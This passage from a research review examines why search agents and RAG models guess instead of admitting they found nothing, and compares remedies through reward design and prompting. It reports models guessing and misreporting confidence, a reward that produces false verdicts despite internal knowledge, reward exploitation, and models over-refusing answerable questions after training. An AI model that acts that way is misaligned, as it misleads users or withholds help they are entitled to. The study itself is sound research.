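The size of the incentive also matters. In the worked example, guessing gains two points in a hundred but adds 18 errors, and a developer may care more about the errors. OpenAI writes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations", and its published guidelines for its models rank a wrong answer below no answer. It released GPT-5-mini while the main leaderboards still rewarded guesses, and that model abstained on 63% of the SimpleQA questions, which lowered its accuracy by almost six points.

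## Do grading incentives explain how models behave?

Test scores can shape a model's behaviour in two ways. In selection, developers compare versions of a model, or methods of training it, and keep whichever scores higher. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's answers and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can overrule a benchmark when choosing what to release, but in reinforcement learning the reward applies to every batch of answers without anyone deciding that it should. The same questions can serve both purposes. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* gives the example of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that appears on leaderboards and also supplies training rewards.

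### Selection by accuracy

Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations and looked at whether models using it would score higher on accuracy. The model answers a question twice, checks whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. They ran this on the SimpleQA questions with four strong models. The error rates below are calculated from their published accuracy and net scores, so rounding may put them off by a point.

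| Model | Correct, no check | Correct, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors but lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it in every case.

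This shows what a developer who maximized accuracy would do, which may differ from what real developers do. The check also needs two answers and a comparison for each question, so a company might reject it because of the cost. Kalai and colleagues don't offer direct evidence, such as a record of a developer dropping a method because it lowered a benchmark score. OpenAI did the opposite when it released GPT-5-mini even though abstaining lowered the model's accuracy.

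### How developers reward search agents

Reinforcement learning requires less interpretation because researchers publish the rewards. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models with three and seven billion parameters as search agents.

The reward is 1 for an exact match with the reference answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of how the model searched or whether the results supported the answer. The training update uses only the words the model wrote, so the model doesn't learn to imitate the retrieved text. The instructions let the model search any number of times and answer once it needs no more knowledge, but they don't cover what to do if the searches fail.

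This design spread partly because it improves performance. Jin and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 41% over several RAG methods for the larger model. *R1-Searcher* (2025) first teaches the model to use the search tool, then rewards it for solving questions with the tool. *To Answer or to Abstain* replaces exact matching with a language model judge, which can accept a correct answer in different words.

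### One update with GRPO

Many of these projects use an algorithm called GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model attempts the same question several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the group's average. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*, give the formula

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

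A positive advantage makes the words of that attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely.

Suppose a search has failed and the model makes eight attempts. In four it says "I don't know", and in the other four it guesses. One guess happens to be right. The rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, so

mean = 1/8 = 0.125

standard deviation = √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.331

advantage of the lucky guess = (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ +2.65

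advantage of every other attempt = (0 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ −0.38.

(Some software computes the standard deviation slightly differently, which gives +2.47 and −0.35.) Each of the three wrong guesses gets the same advantage as each of the four abstentions. The advantages of the four guesses sum to about +1.51, and those of the four abstentions to about −1.51. The update therefore moves the model from abstaining towards guessing, even though three of the four guesses were false.

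If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, whether the attempts were invented answers or honest abstentions. Lin and colleagues describe DAPO, a variant of the algorithm that drops such questions from training, along with those that every attempt gets right.

The pressure to guess therefore comes from questions on which guesses sometimes succeed. If each guess has a 10% chance of being right, a group of eight guesses contains at least one correct answer 57% of the time. For a birthday, where each guess has a 1 in 365 chance, the figure is about 2%. A model that learns to guess on the first kind of question may still guess when asked for a birthday.

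Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive a general expression for a version of GRPO that leaves out the division by the standard deviation. Applied to right-or-wrong grading, it gives

expected push towards answering = (n − 1) × h × (1 − h) × q,

where n is the number of attempts, h the probability that the model answers instead of abstaining, and q the chance that an answer is right. The push is never negative, so this reward can't teach a model to abstain. It is largest when the model answers half the time, and it falls to zero when the model always answers, since there are no abstentions left to discourage.

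### Does this training lower abstention?

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested the prediction on four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, rewarding only correct solutions, and then gave it questions with no answer. In one question, somebody writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, leaving numbers that average 35 7/17. The original problem is solvable because it says that the numbers start at 1. Without that detail, a model trained this way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

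Refusals fell for all four models after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards, and the other three models ended at 0% or 1% on that set. The researchers call this loss the "hallucination tax". When they replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded refusals on those, the same Qwen model declined 85%. Only some questions and their rewards had changed, so this is good evidence that the rewards mattered.

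The size of the effect is less certain, because Shi and colleagues counted a refusal only if the model wrote "I don't know" in a set format. A model that explained in other words what was missing would count as guessing. The models also had no search tool.

The Tülu models are a second case. They came to abstain less often during the training stage that rewarded checkable answers, and Kirichenko and colleagues report consistent results for the 70-billion-parameter version. *KARL* (2026) treats the loss of abstention as a general tendency of such rewards, but it relies partly on Shi and colleagues' result, so it adds little independent support.

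Search agents make this question harder to answer. In *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) introduced SeekBench, a test that labels the evidence an agent has at each step. They compared the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with four agents trained with reinforcement learning, including Search-R1.

| Model | Answered without ever finding good evidence | Found good evidence but gave no answer |
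|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 63.1% | 3.0% |
| Ordinary model with worked examples | 51.1% | 2.4% |
| Agents after reinforcement learning | 35.3% | 8.5% |

If outcome rewards simply taught guessing, the first column should rise from top to bottom. It falls by almost half. (The much higher figure that DoGBench cites from SeekBench probably comes from a different measure.)

There are several possible reasons. Reinforcement learning also teaches an agent to search better, and an agent that finds good evidence more often has fewer occasions to answer without it. The second column seems to include any run that ended with no answer, so some of the apparent caution may come from agents that ran out of steps. Shao and colleagues also removed questions on which an agent earned full credit for a speculative answer while a stronger model abstained. For example, an agent asked who developed the CPU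 might name John von Neumann and match the answer key, although its sources identified no single developer. Removing such questions makes the test fairer but also excludes some cases in which guessing earned credit.

The simple prediction still fails, but these findings suggest that a right-or-wrong reward teaches a search agent to search better, which reduces its need to guess, while giving it no reason to abstain when the search still fails. When the trained agents answered without good evidence, they were right 8.4% of the time, so the reward scheme rewarded about one in twelve of these guesses and did not penalize the rest.

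### What users prefer

Developers also train models on people's judgements of which of two responses is better. If people prefer a confident guess to an admission that the search found nothing, this training would reward guessing even if every benchmark changed its scoring.

For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes over seven weeks. Users asked a question, saw responses from two unnamed models with web search, and could vote for one. For about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim next to it. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate the association between each type of citation and winning. A coefficient of zero means no association.

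Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. On the study's normalized scale, one more unit of either raises the odds of winning by about a third. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant association with winning. Users evidently didn't check most of the links, so an invented answer with an irrelevant citation might do about as well as one with a real source.

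These are correlations. Longer responses also won more often, and they probably contain more citations of every kind. More importantly, the study didn't compare a guess with an abstention, so it can't show that users would have voted for the guess. It does show that votes are a weak safeguard against guesses that look well sourced.

Other evidence suggests that human preferences don't always favour guessing. Abstention generally improved in the Tülu models during preference training. The preprint from OpenAI and Georgia Tech also lists training on human feedback among the methods that have reduced hallucinations. A user may reasonably want a guess, as long as it is labelled as one. A film title offered as "possibly" the answer is not a hallucination, and it gives the user something to look up.

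### Falling error rates

Hallucinations have become less common while accuracy tests dominated the leaderboards, which is odd if those tests encourage hallucination. Kalai and colleagues accept that rates have "decreased substantially since early models". Developers have reason to reduce hallucinations, since a chatbot that invents legal cases embarrasses its maker, and they already have methods for training models to abstain. On this view, leaderboards are a minor influence and the remaining errors persist because the problem is technically hard.

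Error rates can fall under right-or-wrong grading because many improvements, such as more knowledge or better search, also raise accuracy. This grading conflicts with reducing errors only when a developer does so by making the model abstain. A falling error rate therefore can't show by itself whether grading incentives explain how models behave. It would help to know how often each generation of models abstained on the questions it couldn't answer. If that share stayed low while accuracy rose, the incentive explanation would look stronger.

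The reply that grading only slows progress is hard to test, however, because almost any trend in error rates is compatible with it unless somebody can estimate how fast errors would have fallen under different tests. The release of GPT-5-mini shows that the incentive isn't decisive, but we still don't know whether its effect is large.

### Guessing before any reward

Models also guess before reinforcement learning begins. *To Answer or to Abstain* first fine-tuned a Qwen model on 5,000 example searches by a larger model. The fine-tuned model abstained on 0.0% of test questions, so the right-or-wrong reward used later can't have caused its guessing. After reinforcement learning with that reward, it abstained on 0.2% in one run and 1.2% in another.

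The Tülu results give a similar reason for caution. Abstention on questions with missing background information fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning, when the model was learning to imitate example answers and was not being rewarded for correctness. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the examples included too few such questions.

Both findings are consistent with Kalai and colleagues' account, which attributes the first guesses to pretraining and only their persistence to grading. The formula for the expected push also fits. A model that always answers gets no push in either direction, so a right-or-wrong reward doesn't change that habit. Shi and colleagues' mathematics experiments support the stronger claim that the reward teaches models to guess, because their models abstained less after training than before. For search agents, the evidence so far supports only the weaker claim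 that the reward lets existing guessing persist.

### Misjudged evidence

An agent may also give a wrong answer because it has misread the evidence. If it mistakes a page about one Michael Batkin for a page about another, it may be highly confident in its answer, and a highly confident model should answer under almost any scoring rule. Changing the incentive would not prevent this kind of error.

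When Kalai and colleagues offered four strong models three quarters of a point for abstaining, each would have scored higher by abstaining every time. The models answered too often even though the scoring rewarded abstaining, so they must have misjudged their chances of being right or failed to act on the stated rule.

In other cases the model has the information but its answer doesn't reflect it, as with the reasoning models in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*. Bottman and Oblomkov show that a reward can produce the same mismatch. They trained a three-billion-parameter model to say whether a statement follows from a list of facts and rules. The model received a fixed reward for answering "derivable", even without a valid proof, but was rewarded for "underivable" only if it gave a correct supporting list. When the fixed reward was high enough, the model gave the honest verdict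 on at most a fifth of the underivable statements.

Before this training, the researchers had fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity. In the models that had stopped giving honest verdicts, the classifier still scored a random derivable statement above a random underivable one 92–99% of the time. The reward had changed the models' answers without destroying their ability to tell the two apart. But it was a much stronger incentive than the one to guess after a failed search, because the false verdict was rewarded every time, while a guess would be rewarded only once in ten or twelve times.

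Misjudgement and incentives overlap as explanations. Right-or-wrong grading doesn't reward models for judging the evidence well, so it may be partly responsible when they judge it poorly.

### How to separate the explanations

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) identifies the main gap in Kalai and colleagues' case, which is that they name both a lack of ability and a lack of incentive as causes of hallucination but don't separate the two by experiment. The paper presents itself as a complement to their argument, "not a correction of it". It compares questions about obscure but real items with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to retrieve the facts in both cases, but the honest response differs, so a difference in behaviour is harder to attribute to ability.

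For search agents, a cleaner comparison would start with one model that abstains after some failed searches, perhaps 30% of them, so that the rate could rise or fall. Researchers would train copies of it on the same questions with the same search results. One copy would get a right-or-wrong reward, and another would lose points for wrong answers. A third would get random rewards with the same average, to show the effect of the training itself. Bottman and Oblomkov used this kind of control, which they call a lottery. The researchers would then test every copy on questions with sufficient and insufficient context.

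If the reward drives guessing, the first copy should abstain less often than the lottery copy after failed searches, and the second should abstain more often. Abstention should change little when the context is sufficient. If the model can't recognize a failed search, the penalty should raise abstention about equally after failed searches and when the context is sufficient. If guessing comes from earlier training and resists change, all three copies should abstain about as often as they did at the start.

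In *To Answer or to Abstain*, raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.2 increased the fine-tuned agent's abstention rate from 1.2% to 23.9%. Wrong answers fell by about 16 per hundred questions and correct ones by about 6, so the added abstentions mostly replaced wrong answers. Those figures don't separate failed searches from successful ones. Stronger incentives can also make a model abstain too much. In Bottman and Oblomkov's test on school mathematics, a model kept answering when the penalty for an error was about 3 points and almost stopped when it was about 9. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) describes a similar drift towards answering nothing.

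No training experiment can test the selection route, because it depends on what companies decide. Researchers could instead compare models that the same developers released before and after an influential leaderboard started subtracting points for errors. Developers change many other things between releases, so a general rise in abstention would prove little. A larger rise on the types of question the leaderboard covers than on other types would be much harder to explain without the change in scoring.

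## How can a search system be made to admit that it found nothing?

The easiest remedy is for developers to instruct the model, in the prompt, to abstain when the documents don't answer the question. If that isn't enough, they can check each answer before the user sees it, or retrain the model.

### Telling the model to abstain

Instructions work well when the documents simply lack the answer. One added sentence almost stopped the models in Mohammadi's pilot from filling gaps. Setiawan (2026) got a similar result in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* with three open models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. Each question came with five passages and an instruction to abstain if the text didn't contain enough information. When none of the passages held the answer, the models answered at most 1% of the questions.

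Setiawan then edited a passage to support a wrong answer and placed it among four unhelpful ones. For a question about who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You", the original passage names Tami Lynn, and the edited one is identical except that it names Anne Archer. With the same instruction, the models now answered 41.6% of the questions. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted answer and only 3% were right. Prompting the models to reason step by step about whether the text was sufficient lowered the share answered only slightly, to 37.8%.

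The models were arguably following the instruction. The edited passage is sufficient context because it gives a definite answer and nothing else in the prompt contradicts it. The models also got only 12% of these questions right without documents, so they usually lacked the information to detect the error. They abstained more often on questions that needed two facts, perhaps because a swapped name broke the link between the facts and made the passage look odd. This kind of instruction can handle a search that finds nothing, but not one that returns false information.

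The instruction also prevents some correct answers. In Setiawan's test with five good passages, adding it reduced the share of questions answered from 91.7% to 79.3%. Slightly more than half of the lost answers had been wrong, so the instruction removed about six correct answers per hundred questions.

*MisleadQA* (2026) tested a stricter instruction, which told models to use only passages that apply to the question, not to correct them with outside knowledge, and to abstain if none applied or the applicable ones conflicted. When the only passage didn't apply to the question but suggested a wrong answer, the instruction cut the share of questions on which models chose that answer from 29% to 15%. But it also cut correct answers from 57% to 7%, because models that had ignored the passage and answered correctly now abstained. Even when the only passage contained the right answer, the instruction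 lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 91.3%.

That tradeoff may suit an assistant that must answer only from a company's own documents, but it is a bad one for a general chatbot, which people expect to know things.

### Checking the answer before the user sees it

One way to catch a misleading passage is to ask the model the same question again without documents. Setiawan made the system abstain if the two answers didn't match and the model was at least 50% confident in the second. When the passages were misleading, the share of questions that the system answered fell from 41.6% to 13.3%. But when the passages were good, the system discarded about half of the model's correct answers. It could abstain even when the documents had corrected an error in the model's memory, which is when documents are most useful.

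A variant used a separate model to judge whether any passage contradicted the remembered answer. It answered 14.0% of the misleading questions and discarded 31% of the correct answers. It failed when the model's memory and the misleading passage contained the same wrong answer. Setiawan presents both checks as diagnostic tools, not as systems ready for use.

Joren and colleagues combined two other signals, the model's confidence and a label for whether the context is sufficient. To measure confidence, they had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro give their two most likely answers with a probability for each, and the system kept the more likely answer. For the open model Gemma, they sampled 20 answers and repeatedly asked it whether they were correct. To produce the label, a separate 24-billion-parameter model, FLAMe, read the documents in chunks and labelled the context sufficient if any one chunk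 was.

The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, a simple formula that turns several inputs into a probability:

risk of a wrong answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × confidence + c × sufficient)).

Here "sufficient" is 1 or 0, and the researchers chose a, b and c to fit examples whose correct answers they knew. The system abstains if the risk is above a cut-off. This amounts to two confidence thresholds, with the lower one for answers with sufficient context. A model might need to be 50% confident to answer when the documents look sufficient and 80% confident when they don't.

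This system's precision was 2–10% higher than that of a system that used confidence alone and answered as many questions. The largest gains were for Gemma on HotpotQA when it answered only the questions with the lowest risk. Gemini gained more than 5% on the same questions when it answered about 70% of them. On MuSiQue, where Gemma got only 18.4% of the questions right, the fitted value of c was zero, so the label made no difference. Joren and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's low accuracy. Splitting the context into chunks may also have contributed, because MuSiQue questions need several facts, and FLAMe could label a context insufficient when those facts were in different chunks.

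A simpler system would abstain whenever the context was insufficient. The more a model knows, the more correct answers this rule loses. On MuSiQue, GPT-4o would lose about 34 correct answers per hundred questions but Gemma only about six, since Gemma rarely found the right answer without sufficient context.

Because the check runs separately from the model, a developer can change the cut-off without retraining anything, and could set it higher for film trivia than for medical advice. When the system abstains, it still has the sufficiency label, which it could use to show the user whether the search found too little or the model's confidence was low, or to start another search.

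RAGAS faithfulness, a standard automatic score for how much of a response the supplied text supports, is not a suitable check here. It treats "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement, so a system that blocked low-scoring responses could block honest admissions that the search had failed. When Mohammadi tried the score on 20 responses, none got full marks, including five that Mohammadi had judged free of unsupported claims.

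### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

Joren and colleagues also tried to teach the small model Mistral to abstain by fine-tuning it on 2,000 examples. In one version, every example kept its original answer. In two others, they replaced the answer with "I don't know" in 400 examples, picked at random in one version and from those with insufficient context in the other. The table shows the results on MuSiQue with retrieved documents.

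| Training examples | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 28.8% | 59.4% | 11.8% |
| Original answers only | 31.4% | 68.6% | 0% |
| "I don't know" in 400 random examples | 23.0% | 75.8% | 1.2% |
| "I don't know" in 400 insufficient examples | 23.0% | 74.8% | 2.2% |

After fine-tuning on examples that included refusals, the model abstained less than before. Only a fifth of the examples had their answers changed to refusals, and many of the others also had insufficient context. In the HotpotQA version of the experiment, where wrong answers also rose, about 56% of the examples had insufficient context. The 400 changed answers covered only about a third of these, and the rest taught the model to answer anyway. Of the copies of the model saved during training, Joren and colleagues also kept the one with the most correct answers, which favours guessing. The experiment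 is better evidence against this training setup than against fine-tuning in general.

Other training methods have the opposite problem and can make models refuse questions they could have answered. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that replaces the training answer with "I don't know" only for questions that a model got wrong in all of 256 attempts. Without documents, it cut Qwen2.5-7B's errors from 61.4% to 11.3% of questions, but also cut its correct answers from 22.7% to 9.8%. With documents, errors fell from 46.5% to 35.6%, and correct answers hardly changed. Refusals also spread to unrelated tasks. One fine-tuned model refused 91.3% of school mathematics problems, and its accuracy on them fell from 83.0% to 2.4%.

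*To Answer or to Abstain* reports the best result for a search agent. When refusals made up 10% of the example searches, precision rose from 53.0% to 59.3% and accuracy fell by only half a point. The paper treats this as a failure because tripling the share of refusals didn't make the agent abstain more often. Still, it seems a developer who is going to fine-tune the agent anyway could get this improvement with little extra work.

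### A fixed reward for abstaining

Reinforcement learning can make abstaining pay. Wei and colleagues gave a model +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. If p is the model's chance of being right, answering has an expected reward of

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

which is better than abstaining only if p is above 50%.

They trained the models on CRAG, a set of questions for testing RAG, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets, with and without retrieved documents. When given documents, Llama-3.1-8B trained with a right-or-wrong reward got 52.2% of questions right on average and 47.7% wrong, so it almost never abstained. Trained with the new reward, it got 44.4% right and 18.8% wrong, and abstained on the remaining 37%. It abstained on 84.5% of the CRAG questions that hardly any method could answer, while some of the other models answered nearly all of them wrongly.

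Raising the reward for abstaining to 0.5 moves the break-even point to 75%. On CRAG, this reduced wrong answers from 19.4% to 15.8%, but it also reduced correct ones from 56.6% to 50.5%. Losing more correct answers than wrong ones is expected, because the questions affected should be those on which the model has a 50–75% chance of being right.

A fixed reward for abstaining can also ruin an agent that is still learning to search. *To Answer or to Abstain* gave an agent 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and only 0.05 for abstaining. The agent started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without any example searches. After training, it abstained on 99.9% of questions and answered none correctly. The same training with no reward for abstaining produced an agent that was right 49.3% of the time.

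The way GRPO compares attempts probably explains why such a small reward did so much damage. Suppose an agent that can't yet search well makes 16 attempts at a question, and 15 are wrong answers and one is an abstention. Under GRPO, this gives

advantage of abstaining = √15 ≈ 3.87

whether the reward for abstaining is 0.05 or 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the reward. While most groups contain no correct answer, the agent therefore gets a strong push towards abstaining. Once all 16 attempts are abstentions, every advantage is zero, and the agent has no way to learn that searching might pay.

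For the same reason, adding a constant to all the rewards or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change the advantages. The rewards Wei and colleagues used, +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, are equivalent to 1, 0.5 and 0. Their reward for abstaining was in effect ten times the reward that made the search agent collapse, yet their models kept answering, probably because they were given documents and didn't have to learn to search. Llama-3.1-8B already answered 37.7% of the questions correctly before training, so many groups contained a correct answer that earned more than an abstention.

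A warm start has a similar effect. When *To Answer or to Abstain* first fine-tuned the agent on example searches, the agent refused only 44.1% of questions, even with a fixed reward of 0.8.

### A reward set for each question

The paper's own method, AWA-RL (short for abstention-aware reinforcement learning), gives a larger reward for abstaining on questions that the agent is likely to get wrong. Before this training begins, a version of the agent that doesn't abstain attempts every training question several times. The share of correct attempts is an estimate of p, the chance of success on that question, and the method raises any estimate below 5% to 5%. The starting reward for abstaining is then

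1 − p^γ,

where γ, which the paper calls the "courage" factor, is between 0 and 1. Correct answers still earn 1 and wrong ones 0, so the expected reward for answering is p. Answering pays better than abstaining when

p > 1 − p^γ, or p + p^γ > 1.

With γ = 1, this means that p must be above 50%. With γ = 0.2, the break-even point is about 25%, because 0.25^0.2 ≈ 0.76 and 0.25 + 0.76 ≈ 1.01. A smaller γ makes the agent more willing to answer, and at γ = 0 abstaining earns nothing. The paper's explanation would put the break-even point for γ = 0.2 at only about 3%, because it treats p^γ as the expected reward for answering. That figure is wrong for the starting reward, where a correct answer earns 1 whatever γ is.

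A second step adjusts this reward during training to keep the agent from refusing too often or too rarely. Write b for the starting reward, s for the share of attempts in the current batch that are refusals, and e for the expected share, which is 1 minus the batch average of p^γ. The adjusted reward is

b − (b + 1) × (s − e)/(1 − e) if s is above e, and

b + (1 − b) × (e − s)/e if s is below e.

If every attempt is a refusal, the reward drops to −1. If none is, it rises to 1.

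In a batch where every question has p = 0.25 and γ = 0.2, b and e are both about 0.24. If the agent refuses 40% of the time, the reward for abstaining falls to about −0.02, slightly below the reward for a wrong answer. If it refuses only 10% of the time, the reward for abstaining rises to about 0.69, and answering is the better choice only when the chance of success is above 69%. The adjustment can therefore move the break-even point far from 25%, so γ sets a target refusal rate as much as a threshold for each question. To avoid reacting to chance variation, the method averages the gap between actual and expected refusals over recent batches and changes the reward only in steps. It also rewards citations that cover every step of the reasoning, so that the agent keeps improving its searches.

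The next table shows results after a warm start, averaged over three sets of questions that need several facts to answer. The break-even points come from the formula before the batch adjustment, and the share of wrong answers comes from the published accuracy and refusal rates.

| γ | Break-even chance | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
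| 0.125 | 19% | 54.5% | 33.0% | 12.5% | 62.8% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 48.4% | 21.0% | 30.6% | 69.9% |
| 1 | 50% | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% | 73.8% |

At γ = 0.2, the agent gave about 16 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than at γ = 0, and only about 2 fewer correct ones. The loss of accuracy could partly be chance, since two runs with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward and the same warm start differed by 0.8 points (54.4% and 55.2%). The ten-point gain in precision is much larger than that difference.

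AWA-RL also prevented the collapse. Without a warm start, an agent trained with γ = 0.2 refused 24.6% of questions, with 45.9% accuracy and 59.1% precision. With no reward for abstaining, accuracy was 49.3% and precision was 50.0%.

After a warm start, its advantage over a fixed reward depends on how cautious the agent has to be. A fixed reward of 0.2 gave almost the same share of wrong answers as γ = 0.2 (27.3% against 27.9%) but about four percentage points fewer correct ones. For a more cautious agent, the advantage nearly disappears. A fixed reward of 0.6 gave 43.8% correct and 14.1% wrong, compared with 45.8% and 15.9% for γ = 1, and which is better depends on how much weight one gives to avoiding wrong answers.

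The evidence comes from one model with seven billion parameters, searching a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. At the recommended setting, about a third of the answers it chose to give were still wrong. The results also don't show how many refusals followed a failed search. The prompt allowed the agent to reply "not enough information" if it couldn't answer using the search engine, but the estimate of p doesn't distinguish missing evidence from bad reasoning. Before training, the researchers removed the questions that the model got wrong in every attempt, because an ordinary agent learns nothing from them. These questions probably included many of the clearest cases for abstaining.

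Linking the reward to past performance may also lead an agent to refuse more questions about minority cultures and less common languages, because models tend to know less about them. The paper acknowledges this. Refusing those questions is still better than inventing answers, but some users would be told "not enough information" much more often than others.

### Paying only when every attempt fails

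*BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler test of whether a question is too hard. Its search agent makes eight attempts, and an "I don't know" earns 0.5 only if none of the eight gets the answer. The researchers first confirmed that an ordinary reward for correct answers discourages abstention. On 80 questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained about 19% of the time, and a version trained to search with that reward abstained about 4% of the time. The sample is small, but it supports the claim that such a reward teaches search agents to guess, while the earlier evidence showed only that it lets existing guessing persist.

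The condition on the reward wasn't enough to stop the agent from giving up too readily. Early in training, most hard questions have no correct attempt, so the agent could earn 0.5 by abstaining. BAPO therefore keeps the reward off at first, unless abstentions fall below 5%, and turns it on fully once accuracy stops improving. Even then, it withholds the reward when the eight attempts give at least four different answers, on the assumption that the agent is still exploring.

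That last rule is debatable, because many different answers may also mean the agent is guessing, which is when it should abstain. Removing the rule made little difference in a test with a three-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell from 44.8% to 43.3%, and refusals rose from 16.8% to 20.4%. When the reward was also left on from the start, refusals rose to 35.2%. A fixed reward of 0.5 for every "I don't know", whether or not another attempt had succeeded, raised them to 53.1%.

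TruthRL, AWA-RL and BAPO all have results for Qwen2.5-7B with retrieval, so their gains over a reward for correct answers alone can be compared. The shares for BAPO and the abstention rates for TruthRL are calculated from the published averages.

| Method | Correct, ordinary reward | Correct, new reward | Wrong, ordinary reward | Wrong, new reward | Abstained, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
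| TruthRL | 47.9% | 37.6% | 50.1% | 14.6% | 47.8% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 55.2% | 52.9% | 43.6% | 27.9% | 19.2% |
| BAPO | 51.7% | 50.5% | 48.3% | 35.9% | 13.6% |

TruthRL avoided about 3 wrong answers for each correct one it gave up, AWA-RL about 7 and BAPO about 11. BAPO isn't necessarily the best method, because the questions differed and a method that abstains more has to give up answers that are more likely to be right. TruthRL's model also read documents that the researchers supplied, while the other two methods trained agents to search.

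BAPO's refusals were mostly reasonable. Given five attempts each, an agent trained with the ordinary reward also failed on 76.7% of the questions that the seven-billion-parameter BAPO agent refused. The ordinary agent could answer the rest, roughly a quarter, at least some of the time. Liu and colleagues tested models of up to 14 billion parameters on a fixed Wikipedia collection, which is tidier than the web.

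Estimates made before training can go out of date as the model improves. Wei and colleagues tried giving a reward of +1 for abstaining on questions the model had failed in advance testing, but it didn't help, and they blamed this problem. AWA-RL has the same weakness because it fixes p in advance and updates only the batch-wide adjustment.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, instead calculate the reward for abstaining from the other attempts in the same group. Suppose that three of eight attempts abstain, four are wrong and one is right. Starting from the assumption that any success rate is equally likely, the method works out an 89% probability that the model's true success rate is below one half. The reward for abstaining is

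0.5 × (2 × 0.89 − 1) ≈ 0.39.

If four of the five answers had been right and one wrong, abstaining would have earned −0.39. An abstention never earns less than a wrong answer, though, since wrong answers earn −1 or less. The method also penalizes a wrong answer more when the model gave its words a high probability. In tests with supplied documents, it raised precision and cut the average calibration error by 30.8%. It can't correct a model that always abstains, because it has no answers in the group to measure.

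### Paying for honest confidence

A model can also answer every question and say how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to state a confidence q with each answer. The reward is

y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward works out as

p² − (q − p)².

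The second term is zero when the stated confidence q equals p, the chance of being right, so accurate confidence gives the highest expected score. The remaining term, p², is highest for the answer most likely to be right. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.01 on average if the model states 10% confidence and −0.63 if it states 90%. This scoring doesn't discourage the guess, but it rewards the model for labeling it as one. A system could then replace low-confidence answers with "I found nothing reliable".

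Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions with eight paragraphs each. They removed one of the paragraphs needed for the answer in a third of the examples, both in another third, and none in the rest. This imitates a partial or failed search, but the model couldn't search for more. Compared with training on a right-or-wrong reward, their method reduced calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.1%. On six other sets of questions, calibration error was 0.21, which is less than half that of the ordinary model but still large.

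Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a cut-off will work. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 62% would be almost perfectly calibrated here, but nobody could use that number to decide which answers to hide. The trained model did better. In a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one wrong answer, it gave the correct one higher confidence about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is useful, but any cut-off that let most correct answers through would also let through many wrong ones.

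The method worked less well with search agents. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that the same reward gave the lowest calibration error of those it compared, but significantly reduced accuracy. Judging by the formula, an agent could exploit the reward by always reporting no confidence (q = 0), since it would then receive 0 whether its answer was right or wrong and gain nothing from better answers. *The Confidence Dichotomy* concludes that training must strictly separate the rewards for correct and wrong answers. The mathematical result of Damani and colleagues still holds, but it describes the best possible behaviour, and training can produce something worse.

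### Paying for useful searches

All these rewards act on the final response. Sun, Wu and Mao (2026), in *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable*, reward the decisions that lead up to it. They first measured how the accuracy of a model's intermediate conclusions varies with the probability it gives to its own words, using 50,000 points at which an agent had searched. This lets them estimate during training how reliable a conclusion is. If the agent goes on without searching, it earns more when its current conclusion looks reliable. If it searches, its reward is

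estimated reliability with the new passages − estimated reliability without them.

A search that finds nothing useful should therefore earn about zero, and one that makes the agent less sure should lose points.

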